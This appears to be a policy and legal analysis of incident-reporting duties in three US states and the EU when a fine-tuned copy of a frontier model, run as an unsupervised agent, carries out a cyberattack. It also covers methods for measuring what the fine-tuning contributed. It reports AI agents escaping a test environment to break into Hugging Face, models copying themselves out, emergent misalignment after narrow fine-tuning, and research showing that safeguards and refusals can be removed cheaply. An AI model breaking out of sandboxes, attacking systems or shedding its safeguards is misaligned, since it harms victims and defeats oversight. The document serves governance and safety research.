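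The bar for reporting is high in practice too. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks that was a mistake. If the law doesn't cover a break-in by a developer's own unmodified models, it will probably not cover many smaller incidents involving modified copies.

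A could still report the incident to the states voluntarily. California and Illinois encourage reports about general-purpose models below the frontier threshold, but New York dropped the sentence encouraging them. None of the three expressly encourages reports about smaller incidents involving frontier models, though those reports would arguably be more useful.

### When the clock starts

| | California | New York | Illinois |
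|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Runs from | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
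| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Amended report | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

New York's deadline has two possible starting points, and the Act doesn't expressly specify which one counts when they fall on different days. For example, a developer could form a reasonable belief on Tuesday and complete a formal determination the following Monday. The earlier date must count, because otherwise a developer could postpone the deadline by postponing its own conclusion. Illinois avoids this problem by using only the reasonable belief.

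The reporting period can start without certainty, but a rumour isn't enough to start it. A newspaper article that names the model and quotes the victims' investigators could support a reasonable belief, while an anonymous post probably could not. In the hypothetical timeline below, the first press reports underestimate the damage.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9:00 | A newspaper links the attack to a version of A's model and puts the damage at $300 million | Below the threshold, so probably no deadline yet |
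| Tuesday 2 March, 10:00 | Victims raise the estimate to $1.2 billion. B confirms that it fine-tuned A's model and that its customer's agent ran unsupervised | A has enough for a reasonable belief |
| Wednesday 3 March, 10:00 | | Deadline for warning a suitable authority, if on Tuesday A also found that the agent was endangering lives |
| Friday 5 March, 10:00 | | New York and Illinois reports due |
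| Monday 8 March, 16:00 | A's safety committee concludes that the event was a critical safety incident | Too late to restart the New York deadline |
| Wednesday 17 March | | California report due, counting from 2 March |

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". A could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when its committee reached a conclusion on 8 March, which would give it until 23 March. A cautious lawyer would count from the first article and file by 16 March. Arguing for the later deadline has little practical value, because A will already have written a report for New York and can send much the same text to California.

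The reporting sections leave a large gap because the deadlines depend on what a developer learns, but there is no express duty to investigate. If A ignored the first article and never contacted B, it might never learn enough to trigger a deadline. For large developers, the requirement to publish a safety framework closes part of this gap. New York requires the framework to describe in detail how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow it. A company that promised in its framework to check credible press reports about modified models would therefore risk a penalty if it deliberately ignored them, but a vague framework would not create that risk.

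### Filing early with errors or filing late

The New York rules are easier to comply with than Burgher Gray implies when it complains of a no-win situation, mainly because the first report can be short. By 5 March, A can give the date of the attack, explain why it thinks the attack qualifies, describe in a paragraph what happened and note that the model was not in internal use. It doesn't have to explain how the agent got in or what B's fine-tuning contributed.

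Suppose A goes further and writes that the agent's hacking skill came from B, but tests in April show that the original model already had it. A may then file an amended report. The first report contained a false statement about catastrophic risk, but the Act's exemption for good-faith statements covers that statement if it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". The circumstances on 5 March were a three-day deadline and no access to B's model.

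The exemption would be much less secure if A left out old test results that cast doubt on its account, or presented a guess as a finding. A could avoid this by writing that it did not yet know where the skill came from.

The Act has no matching exemption for lateness. Uncertainty can delay the start of the 72 hours, because a developer without enough facts has no reasonable belief yet, but once the period starts, the Act gives no extension for a difficult investigation. An incomplete report on time is therefore much safer than a complete one a week late. Reporting is also safer than staying silent in a doubtful case, since the Act sets no penalty for a good-faith report of an event that turns out not to qualify.

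Burgher Gray still has a point about hindsight. An attorney general might argue that A had enough facts on Monday, and A's internal messages could show an engineer saying so. Reasonable people could disagree in the same way about when OpenAI knew enough about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The New York office may also pass A's report to other agencies and must consider sending it to the attorney general. Reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the exemption doesn't expressly stop someone suing A from asking a court for a copy.

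If A learns in April that its March report was wrong, the reporting section permits A to correct it but doesn't require it to. The good-faith exemption seems to depend on what A knew when it made the statement, so A may face no penalty under the Act for leaving the error in place. An official reading an old report therefore can't assume that it contains the developer's current view.

### Who can be fined

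In New York, all frontier developers have to report, but the penalty for failing to do so applies only to large ones, as EconoTimes also explains. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. If A and its affiliates had only $400 million, A would still have to report within 72 hours, but the attorney general could not seek this penalty for a missed report. She can separately sue over repeated or persistent illegality in business, though a single missed report would not clearly qualify.

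California and Illinois both penalize a missed report only if the developer is a large company or has a large affiliate. The argument about B therefore matters less, because even if Illinois's looser definition makes B a frontier developer, B faces no penalty unless it meets that size test. The rule protects small firms from heavy fines, but it also means the penalty gives them no reason to report, and the smallest developers may have the weakest safety teams.

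### How Illinois differs

Illinois goes further than the other two states on outside checks by requiring a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks, not its separate section on incident reporting, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether A should have reported a particular attack. But the framework must describe how A identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor could notice that A's procedures ignore modified copies, or that A has good procedures but didn't use them.

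The Illinois law also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state that they reasonably believe their company has broken the law. This protection could matter when a model has been modified, because outsiders may not know what A learned or when. An engineer at A who saw B's confirmation on 2 March would know that A had missed its Friday deadline.

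The Illinois reporting duty requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short plain description. The state's reporting system must also include a question about internal use. A can therefore prepare one document for New York and Illinois, as long as it sends the Illinois version to both recipients.

### What the state portals ask for

California's portal is already open. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents confidentially. Developers can also submit their periodic summaries of risks from internal use there. The law's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the incident system to collect the same four items as New York's. As members of the public, B or one of the victims could report the attack even if A did not.

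New York opened its portal on 10 November 2026, at first for registration. Large frontier developers have to supply their business names, addresses, three contacts and a list of major owners. For a privately held company, the list covers anyone with a stake of at least 5%. The list could help the office check whether a modifier is unaffiliated with a developer, although a small modifier like B would not have to register. Bot Mutiny notes that the portal is behind a login and that the public will be able to report incidents once the Act takes effect.

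No item that the New York Act requires in an incident report concerns third-party modification. The closest is the question about internal use, which separates a developer's own experiments from everything else but doesn't distinguish A's original model from B's version. The Act lets the office consider further reporting requirements, including requirements for information after an incident. Bot Mutiny's and EconoTimes's accounts of the November launch don't mention a rule or form for modified models.

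California's requirements may change as well. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Unless one of the states adds a question about modification, A will have to use the short plain statement to explain that someone else changed the model.

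## Deciding whether a report is due in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reportable incidents than the three states do. Developer A probably has to report the attack in the EU even in the version with $300 million in damage. Whether Firm B has duties of its own can depend on what it knows about A's training run.

The AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading weights to a public repository puts a model on the market, and the provider is the company that uploaded them, not the repository's host. It doesn't matter where A is based. If A had clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU and offered it only elsewhere, a company that brought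 it into the EU as part of a product would be the provider instead.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a scale that affects the whole EU market. A's model used twenty times that much compute. Providers of such models must report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights under an open-source licence. Since August 2026, the Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, so if A's model is that old, A might not yet be bound in March 2027.

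### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the amount of compute spent on the modification as an indicator of such a change. If it is more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, the modifier is a provider.

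One third of A's 2×10^26 FLOP is about 6.7×10^25. B used 4×10^24 FLOP, about 6% of that threshold, so B is not a provider. On the reported figures, Cursor would be a provider, because it used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base model.

The guidelines have a fallback for a modifier that can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. If the original carries systemic risk, the modifier compares its own compute with a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, or about 3.3×10^24, which B exceeds.

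| What B knows about A's training compute | Threshold (FLOP) | B's 4×10^24 as a share of it | Is B a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows or can estimate the figure | 6.7×10^25 | 6% | No |
| It can do neither | 3.3×10^24 | 120% | Yes |

If B is a provider, the Commission presumes that B's model carries systemic risk too. B then has to notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents itself. B needs less technical documentation than A because it only has to document the modification.

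B could have these duties even if it never sold the model. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models they keep in-house may still fall under the AI Act. The guidelines give the example of a model used for internal processes that are essential to a service for other people.

Unlike B, a customer who fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers never holds the weights. The Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may determine who counts as having modified the model. The developer would therefore probably remain the provider, and the modified model would be another version of the developer's own model.

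### A status that depends on what B knows

The two thresholds differ by a factor of twenty because the fallback treats A's model as if it had only just reached 10^25 FLOP. This is a cautious assumption for a regulator because it gives the lowest threshold a model above that line could have. But two firms could then make identical changes to the same model, and only the less-informed one would have to report.

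B would struggle to qualify for the fallback. For a dense model, in which every weight takes part in every calculation, the guidelines give the approximation C ≈ 6PD, where C is the training compute, P the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. B has the weights, so it can count them. It also doesn't need A's exact total. It only has to show that A used more than 1.2×10^25, because B's 4×10^24 would then be less than a third of A's compute.

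Suppose A's model is dense and has a trillion weights. Its training compute exceeds 1.2×10^25 FLOP if it was trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. One of the small models in the Commission's examples, with 600 million weights, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so A is very unlikely to have used fewer than 2 trillion. The estimate is less certain if A's model uses only a tenth of its weights on each token, as some large models do. The usual adjustment is to count only the weights in use, and B would then have to show that A used more than 20 trillion tokens.

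B's estimate of its own computing matters more under the fallback than under the main test. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. If B's true figure is 4×10^24, B could honestly estimate it as low as 3.1×10^24, which is just under the fallback threshold. B has to count the computing it used to generate private training data, including data it discarded, but not the computing it used for safety tests or failed experiments.

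The Commission may know the answer when B doesn't, because A had to report its training compute, to two significant figures, when it notified the Commission of the model. The Commission's published answers to common questions list computing resources among the things a provider documents for the authorities, but not among the things it must give companies that build on the model. So A can comply with the AI Act without telling B the number it needs.

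A might even benefit from not publishing the figure. If B can't work it out and becomes a provider, A can argue that B's version is a separate model and that B is responsible for reporting on it. The guidelines don't specify a date for judging B's knowledge, so it's unclear whether B would stop being a provider if A published the figure after the attack. The sensible date is when B released its version, because otherwise A could change B's duties afterward by publishing the figure.

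### Whether one third is too high

The main objection to the test is that a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. Someone can remove a model's refusals by training it on a modest set of examples, which takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

The formula C ≈ 6PD shows how demanding the test is. If B trains all of A's weights on d new tokens, it uses about 6Pd operations, which is 6Pd/6PD, or d/D, of the computing A used. B therefore meets the test only if it trains on roughly a third as much data as A did, whatever the data contains. If A trained on 33 trillion tokens, B could add 10 trillion tokens of material on breaking into computers and still not be a provider.

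The threshold is also high in absolute terms. A company can use up to 6.7×10^25 FLOP to modify A's model without becoming a provider, while a new model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Successive modifiers could together add even more. If three firms in turn each add 30% to the computing used for the model they receive, the final model has used about 2.2 times as much as the original (1.3³), and more than half of that total came from the modifiers. None of the three is a provider if each firm's addition is compared only with the model it received, and the guidelines don't address such chains.

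The Commission set a high threshold because, it says, most people who adapt a model should be able to do so without the full burden of a provider's duties. It also wanted a test that small firms could check easily. It expected few modifications to meet the threshold at first and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking". It made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated people who modify large models more harshly. The Commission also argues that it is fair to give the duties to the modifier because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's risks.

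These are decent reasons for a relative threshold, but they do little to justify setting it at a third rather than, say, a twentieth. The argument about foresight is the most interesting one for A. If A can't be expected to foresee the effects of modifications above a third, that implies it should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones, including B's.

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", and the one-third figure is only indicative. B could therefore become a provider under the general test if its fine-tuning plainly caused a significant change in capabilities, even though it used only 2% as much compute as A. In its published answers, the Commission is less flexible and says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one third. The guidelines are the better authority because the Commission formally approved them, but neither text binds a court.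 Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The European Commission doesn't seem to have revised the test in 2026. Its published answers still gave the one-third figure in April, and the official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still carried the original date in May. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose models to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but its description matches the July 2025 text, so these dates are probably mistakes. The EU did amend the AI Act itself in July 2026, through the Digital Omnibus, but none of the eight main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) concerns the test.

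### Whether A must report on B's version

If B isn't a provider, the guidelines don't explicitly say that A must report incidents involving B's version. They treat everything a provider does to its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, but say that "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies it. A could argue from this that B's version has no provider under the AI Act.

That argument is weak for a modification as small as B's. The guidelines compare models with other products, which EU law may treat as new only after important changes. By the same logic, B's version is still A's model because the changes were minor. The duty to report also covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", and A's model could indirectly lead to an attack by supplying the skills that B's version used. A should therefore assume that it has to report. If B passed the one-third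 test, A would have a much better case for leaving the report to B.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The definition, in Article 3(49), is for AI systems, meaning finished products, and the Commission applies it to models as well. It covers four kinds of harm, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

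- someone's death, or serious damage to their health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure that cannot be reversed
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition has no billion-dollar threshold. It also doesn't require the harm to have been foreseeable or the model to have acted without human oversight, so A avoids two of the harder questions it faces in New York. An attack that did $300 million in damage would very likely count as serious harm to property. The main doubt is whether lost business and repair bills are harm to "property" at all. In the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, as Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises it, the permanence of the damage is a factor, so an attack that destroyed data would be a clearer case than one that shut down websites for a day.

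The Commission also treats serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as reportable, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself to outside systems. If someone steals A's weights, A has to report the theft even if nobody gets hurt. The three states count a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the EU might learn of a stolen model well before a modified copy does any damage.

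OpenAI notified EU authorities of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, although California did not require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. This concern is more pressing for modified models. OpenAI's agents got out of the company's own test environment, which looks like a breach related to a model and its infrastructure. If a modified copy on a stranger's machine broke into Hugging Face, A's infrastructure would not be breached. The incident would then be reportable only if it caused one of the four harms, or if "related to the model" includes attacks that a model carries out on others. The guidelines mention "cyberattacks" without specifying whether these are attacks on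 the model or by it.

Most of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models also don't cover a modifier below the threshold. The Commission can demand information from a provider and test its model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These powers seem to cover only providers, so after the attack the Commission could question A but might have no power under these rules to make B answer.

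### What the Code of Practice adds

Commitment 9 of the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how a provider should find out about incidents and what to put in a report, which Article 55 doesn't. The Code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a provider to show that it complies with Article 55. A provider that hasn't signed has to show that its own methods are adequate.

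A signatory to the Code has to look for incidents in outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). If A has signed the Code, it can't ignore the newspaper article about the attack. New York has no equivalent duty, except where a large developer has promised something similar in its own safety framework.

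Signatories must also give downstream developers, users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them. For an open-weight model, A could put a contact address on the download page and in the licence. B would then know where to report an incident, but the Code can't require B to do so because B hasn't signed it.

The report covers more than New York's four items. A has to give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, what A has done in response, and an analysis of the root cause. A can supply very little of this alone, because the chain of events is in the customer's logs and the root cause may lie in B's training data.

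Under the Code, signatories give the required information to the best of their knowledge and note in the report anything they don't yet have. Governor Hochul's memorandum says that a developer "may" describe the limits of its knowledge, whereas a signatory to the Code is expected to do so. Signatories are also expected to investigate causes, so A can't write "unknown" in March and stop investigating.

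The deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm and runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

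In the timeline for March 2027, the newspaper links A's model to the attack on Monday 1 March. The $300 million estimate made New York's deadline doubtful that day, but it does not create the same doubt in the EU. If the article is credible enough to show that A's model was involved, A's report is due by 16 March. If A reasonably waits for B's confirmation on Tuesday, the report is due by 17 March. But if the attack also did lasting damage to a power grid, A would have only until 3 or 4 March, and its EU report would be due before its New York one.

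After the first report, A sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An official who reads A's file while the incident is unresolved can therefore expect it to reflect what A knew no more than four weeks earlier. This is an advantage over the American laws, which let a developer correct its report but don't require it to.

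Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, through a secure platform described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission published a reporting form on 4 November 2025 that follows Commitment 9. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The firm also reports the Commission's warning that the relevant information is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider hears of an incident.

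### Changes to high-risk systems

A second set of reporting duties in the AI Act covers AI systems classed as high-risk because of their purpose. One example is a tool that ranks job applicants, if employers rely mainly on its scores. Under Article 25, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, becomes its provider in place of the original one. This doesn't depend on how much compute they use. If B retrained the model inside a hiring tool and substantially changed how it ranked people, B could become the provider even if it used a tiny fraction of A's compute.

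Article 73 then requires the provider to report serious incidents, normally to a national authority. The time limit starts when the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or sees a reasonable likelihood of one. Taylor Wessing notes that the first report may be incomplete. The provider must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could spoil the evidence.

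These duties have little practical effect for now. The Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones Article 25 and the rules that define high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus doesn't postpone Article 73, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The duty to report is therefore formally in force, but no system counts as high-risk under the AI Act's own rules until December 2027, so it's hard to see who would have to report before then.

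Even after those dates, a system already on the market is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, unless it is for use by public authorities. A modification can therefore bring an old system under the AI Act as well as change who is responsible for it. These rules would not apply to B's customer in the hypothetical case, because an agent for breaking into computers is not on the list of high-risk uses.

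## Testing what the modification contributed

To judge how much its own work contributed to the attack, Developer A needs to know what B's fine-tuning changed. It can test this by running the original and modified models on the same task and counting how often each succeeds. This is more direct than relying on B's 2% share of the computing, which is a poor guide to the effect.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a modifier can raise a model's risk by making it more capable or by weakening its safety features, and can do either by accident. An investigator should look for both. If A's original model refused to write attack code and B's version complied, the ability may already have been in A's weights.

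### The four-way comparison

B's fine-tuning wasn't the only change. B's customer also gave the agent tools, such as a command line, and instructions. The investigator therefore tests each model twice, once with the tools and instructions from the incident and once without them:

1. Get the exact version of the original that B downloaded, B's modified weights, and the customer's tools and instructions.
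2. Build an isolated copy of the network that the agent attacked. The isolation has to be good, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.
3. Define success, and set the same time limit and computing budget for every attempt, before running anything. A would prefer a task that its original fails and B would prefer one that it passes, so neither should choose the task after seeing results.
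4. Run each of the four combinations many times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In the runs without tools, the model gets a plain description of the network and writes out its attack, and the testers run the code.
5. Record refusals separately from failed attempts.

According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. In this case, A, B and B's customer each hold part of that material.

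Suppose the investigator makes 100 attempts with each combination and gets these invented results:

| Successes in 100 attempts (invented) | Without tools | With tools | Added by the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 | 30 | 22 |
| Modified model | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Added by the change in weights | 12 | 22 | |

Changing the weights raises the success rate by 12 points without tools and by 22 points with them. Making both changes raises it by 44 points, which we can divide in two equally valid ways. If we change the weights first, they add 12 points and the tools add 32. If we add the tools first, each change adds 22. The two divisions differ by 10 points, which appear only when the new weights and the tools are combined and so can't be attributed to either B or its customer alone.

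Averaging the two orders would credit the weights with 17 points and the tools with 27, but this is a convention for dividing the 10 points and doesn't establish who caused them. Whether fine-tuning mattered more with tools also depends on the scale. It added more percentage points with tools than without them (22 against 12), but raised the success rate by a smaller multiple (1.7 against 2.5).

The 22-point figure seems the most useful for judging B's part in this attack, because the agent had tools. It compares the attack with what would probably have happened if the customer had run A's original model in the same way. A report should still give all four results, because readers given a single percentage couldn't see which comparison was chosen.

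Combined effects like this also occur in real systems. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had made all of those changes itself, whereas A would have to separate the effects of changes made by two other parties.

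### How much the 22 points can support

If we treat the attempts as independent, the standard error of the 22-point difference is √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.52 × 0.48/100), or about 0.068. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from roughly 9 to 35 points. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the effect could be modest or very large. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many attempts.

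The 10 points that need both changes are much less certain. Their standard error reflects the variation in all four cells and is about 8 points, so the interval runs from about −6 to 26 and includes zero. With about 270 attempts per cell, the interval around the same estimate would just exclude zero. With 100 per cell, A could fairly report that B's fine-tuning helped the agent, but not that it helped more with tools than without.

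These intervals cover only chance variation between attempts, not mistakes in rebuilding the network or the customer's tools, which could easily matter more.

The success rate per attempt can also exaggerate the difference that fine-tuning made, because an unsupervised agent can try again. With ten independent attempts, the original with tools would succeed at least once about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰) and the modified model 99.9% of the time, so B's contribution shrinks from 22 points to about 3. If the victim's defences would have locked the agent out after one failure, the 22 points are the better measure. The logs should show how many times the agent tried.

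Refusals need to be counted separately because a modification can raise the success rate by removing them, without adding skill. Suppose the original refused 20 of its 100 attempts with tools and succeeded in 30 of the other 80. If it had attempted those 20 and succeeded at the same rate, it would have had 7 or 8 more successes. About a third of the 22 points would then come from lost refusals and the rest from added skill. A can check this directly if it keeps an internal version of the original that doesn't refuse.

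### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI has tried to measure how much a determined modifier could add to one of its open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and compared the fine-tuned model with the original and with other companies' models.

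Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the fine-tuned model no longer refused to answer and could browse the web. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model still scored below experts, despite training aimed at that skill.

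Fine-tuning achieved little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Every model failed completely in simulated networks unless it had hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

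These scores are now out of date. The failures in cybersecurity were mostly general ones, such as managing time badly and misusing tools, and a year later OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. Wallace and colleagues caution that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a modifier might have achieved more. The results are still useful because they show that fine-tuning helped most where refusals or a missing tool had limited the model. An investigator who finds a large gain should check those explanations before concluding that B taught the model something new.

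A developer that had run such a study before release would have a head start after an incident, but few would have one. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### Side effects that the modifier may not have intended

B might have fine-tuned the model for an innocent purpose and still made it more dangerous. The best-known evidence comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such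 answers, and models fine-tuned on secure code gave none or almost none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Later work has made the effect look less general. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that a broader set of 48 questions from the original research gave a rate of only 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure and secure code, twice each with different random seeds (numbers that set the random choices in training). Only two models were worse after insecure code in both runs, and three others were worse in one. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training early avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. An investigator could therefore test when the behaviour appeared if B saved copies of the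 model during training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle, and found that the length of the training answers explained part of an earlier result.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, compares eight open-weight models with their own fine-tuned versions across 13 training datasets. It scores each kind of bad behaviour by Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. A rise from 20% to 60% would score 0.5, because it is half the largest rise possible. The average for each model ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The highest figure may partly reflect lost ability, since that model also did worse on ordinary tests. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

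Domingues and colleagues found that among pairs of models with identical misalignment scores on the standard eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one specific behaviour. A general safety score is therefore a poor substitute for testing the behaviour involved in the incident. If the agent deceived a victim's staff, for example, the investigator should test the model for deception.

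Ordinary training data can also weaken safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two general instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions. In every combination, the models complied with more unsafe requests than before. Other behaviours can get better or worse. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports that training on code increased one model's stereotype bias, while training in another setting improved behaviour outside the training task. An investigator therefore can't infer the damage from the subject of B's training data, and B's good intentions are not evidence that its version was safe.

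### Safeguards meant to survive modification

A might argue that it built its model to resist misuse, so any dangerous ability must have come from B. The strength of that argument depends on how hard the safeguard was to undo.

If A's original model refused a request and B's version complied, that is only weak evidence that B contributed much, because B may have done very little to bring about the change. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against a range of modifications. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted only modifications that kept most of the model's general ability. For every model, at least one modification produced a score above 0.74.

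Some defences have done better in their inventors' tests. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports that its safeguard worked as well after harmful training as before it in all six settings. But Hossain and colleagues note that earlier papers often reported resistance to thousands of training steps, and outside testers then found that the best defences lasted only several hundred.

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its original training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to tampering as safeguards added after training did. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the filtering explains the resistance measured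 in that experiment.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a step that actively suppressed medical knowledge during training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest model, with about a billion weights, restoring the knowledge took 20 times as much fine-tuning data as it did after filtering alone, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the original training data.

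Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins out of the training data for biological models with up to 3 billion weights. The filtering worked better on larger models and cost more to reverse in them, but fully reversing its effect in the largest still took only about $80 of computing, or around 2×10^19 FLOP. B used roughly 200,000 times as much computing, but A's model is presumably far larger, and nobody has shown how the cost of reversing filtering grows at that scale.

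None of these experiments filtered out hacking skills. Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones. An agent with a web browser could also look up some of what its training left out. A's safeguards are therefore worth describing in a report, but A still has to test the original model before attributing the agent's skill to B.

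### When nobody can supply the modified model

If B refuses to cooperate or has deleted its version, A can still complete the top row of the table, provided it knows roughly what tools the agent had. If the original succeeds 30 times in 100, A has learned that its model could carry out the attack without B's help. If the original fails all 100 attempts, that is weaker evidence that it couldn't, because its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% and A might have set up the tools badly.

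The agent's outputs could also help. Working attack code shows that the modified model could produce such code with whatever help it had, but not that the original model couldn't. If the logs record the full input at each step, A can give the original model the same inputs and check whether it makes similar choices. This is a decent test of the decisive steps, such as finding the flaw that let the agent in, but a poorer test of the whole attack, because each replayed step starts from a position that the modified model reached.

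Logs can also show that an attack relied mostly on the agent's tools rather than on the model, for example if the agent ran a standard hacking program against an unprotected server. A log that omits the model's planning might give the same impression.

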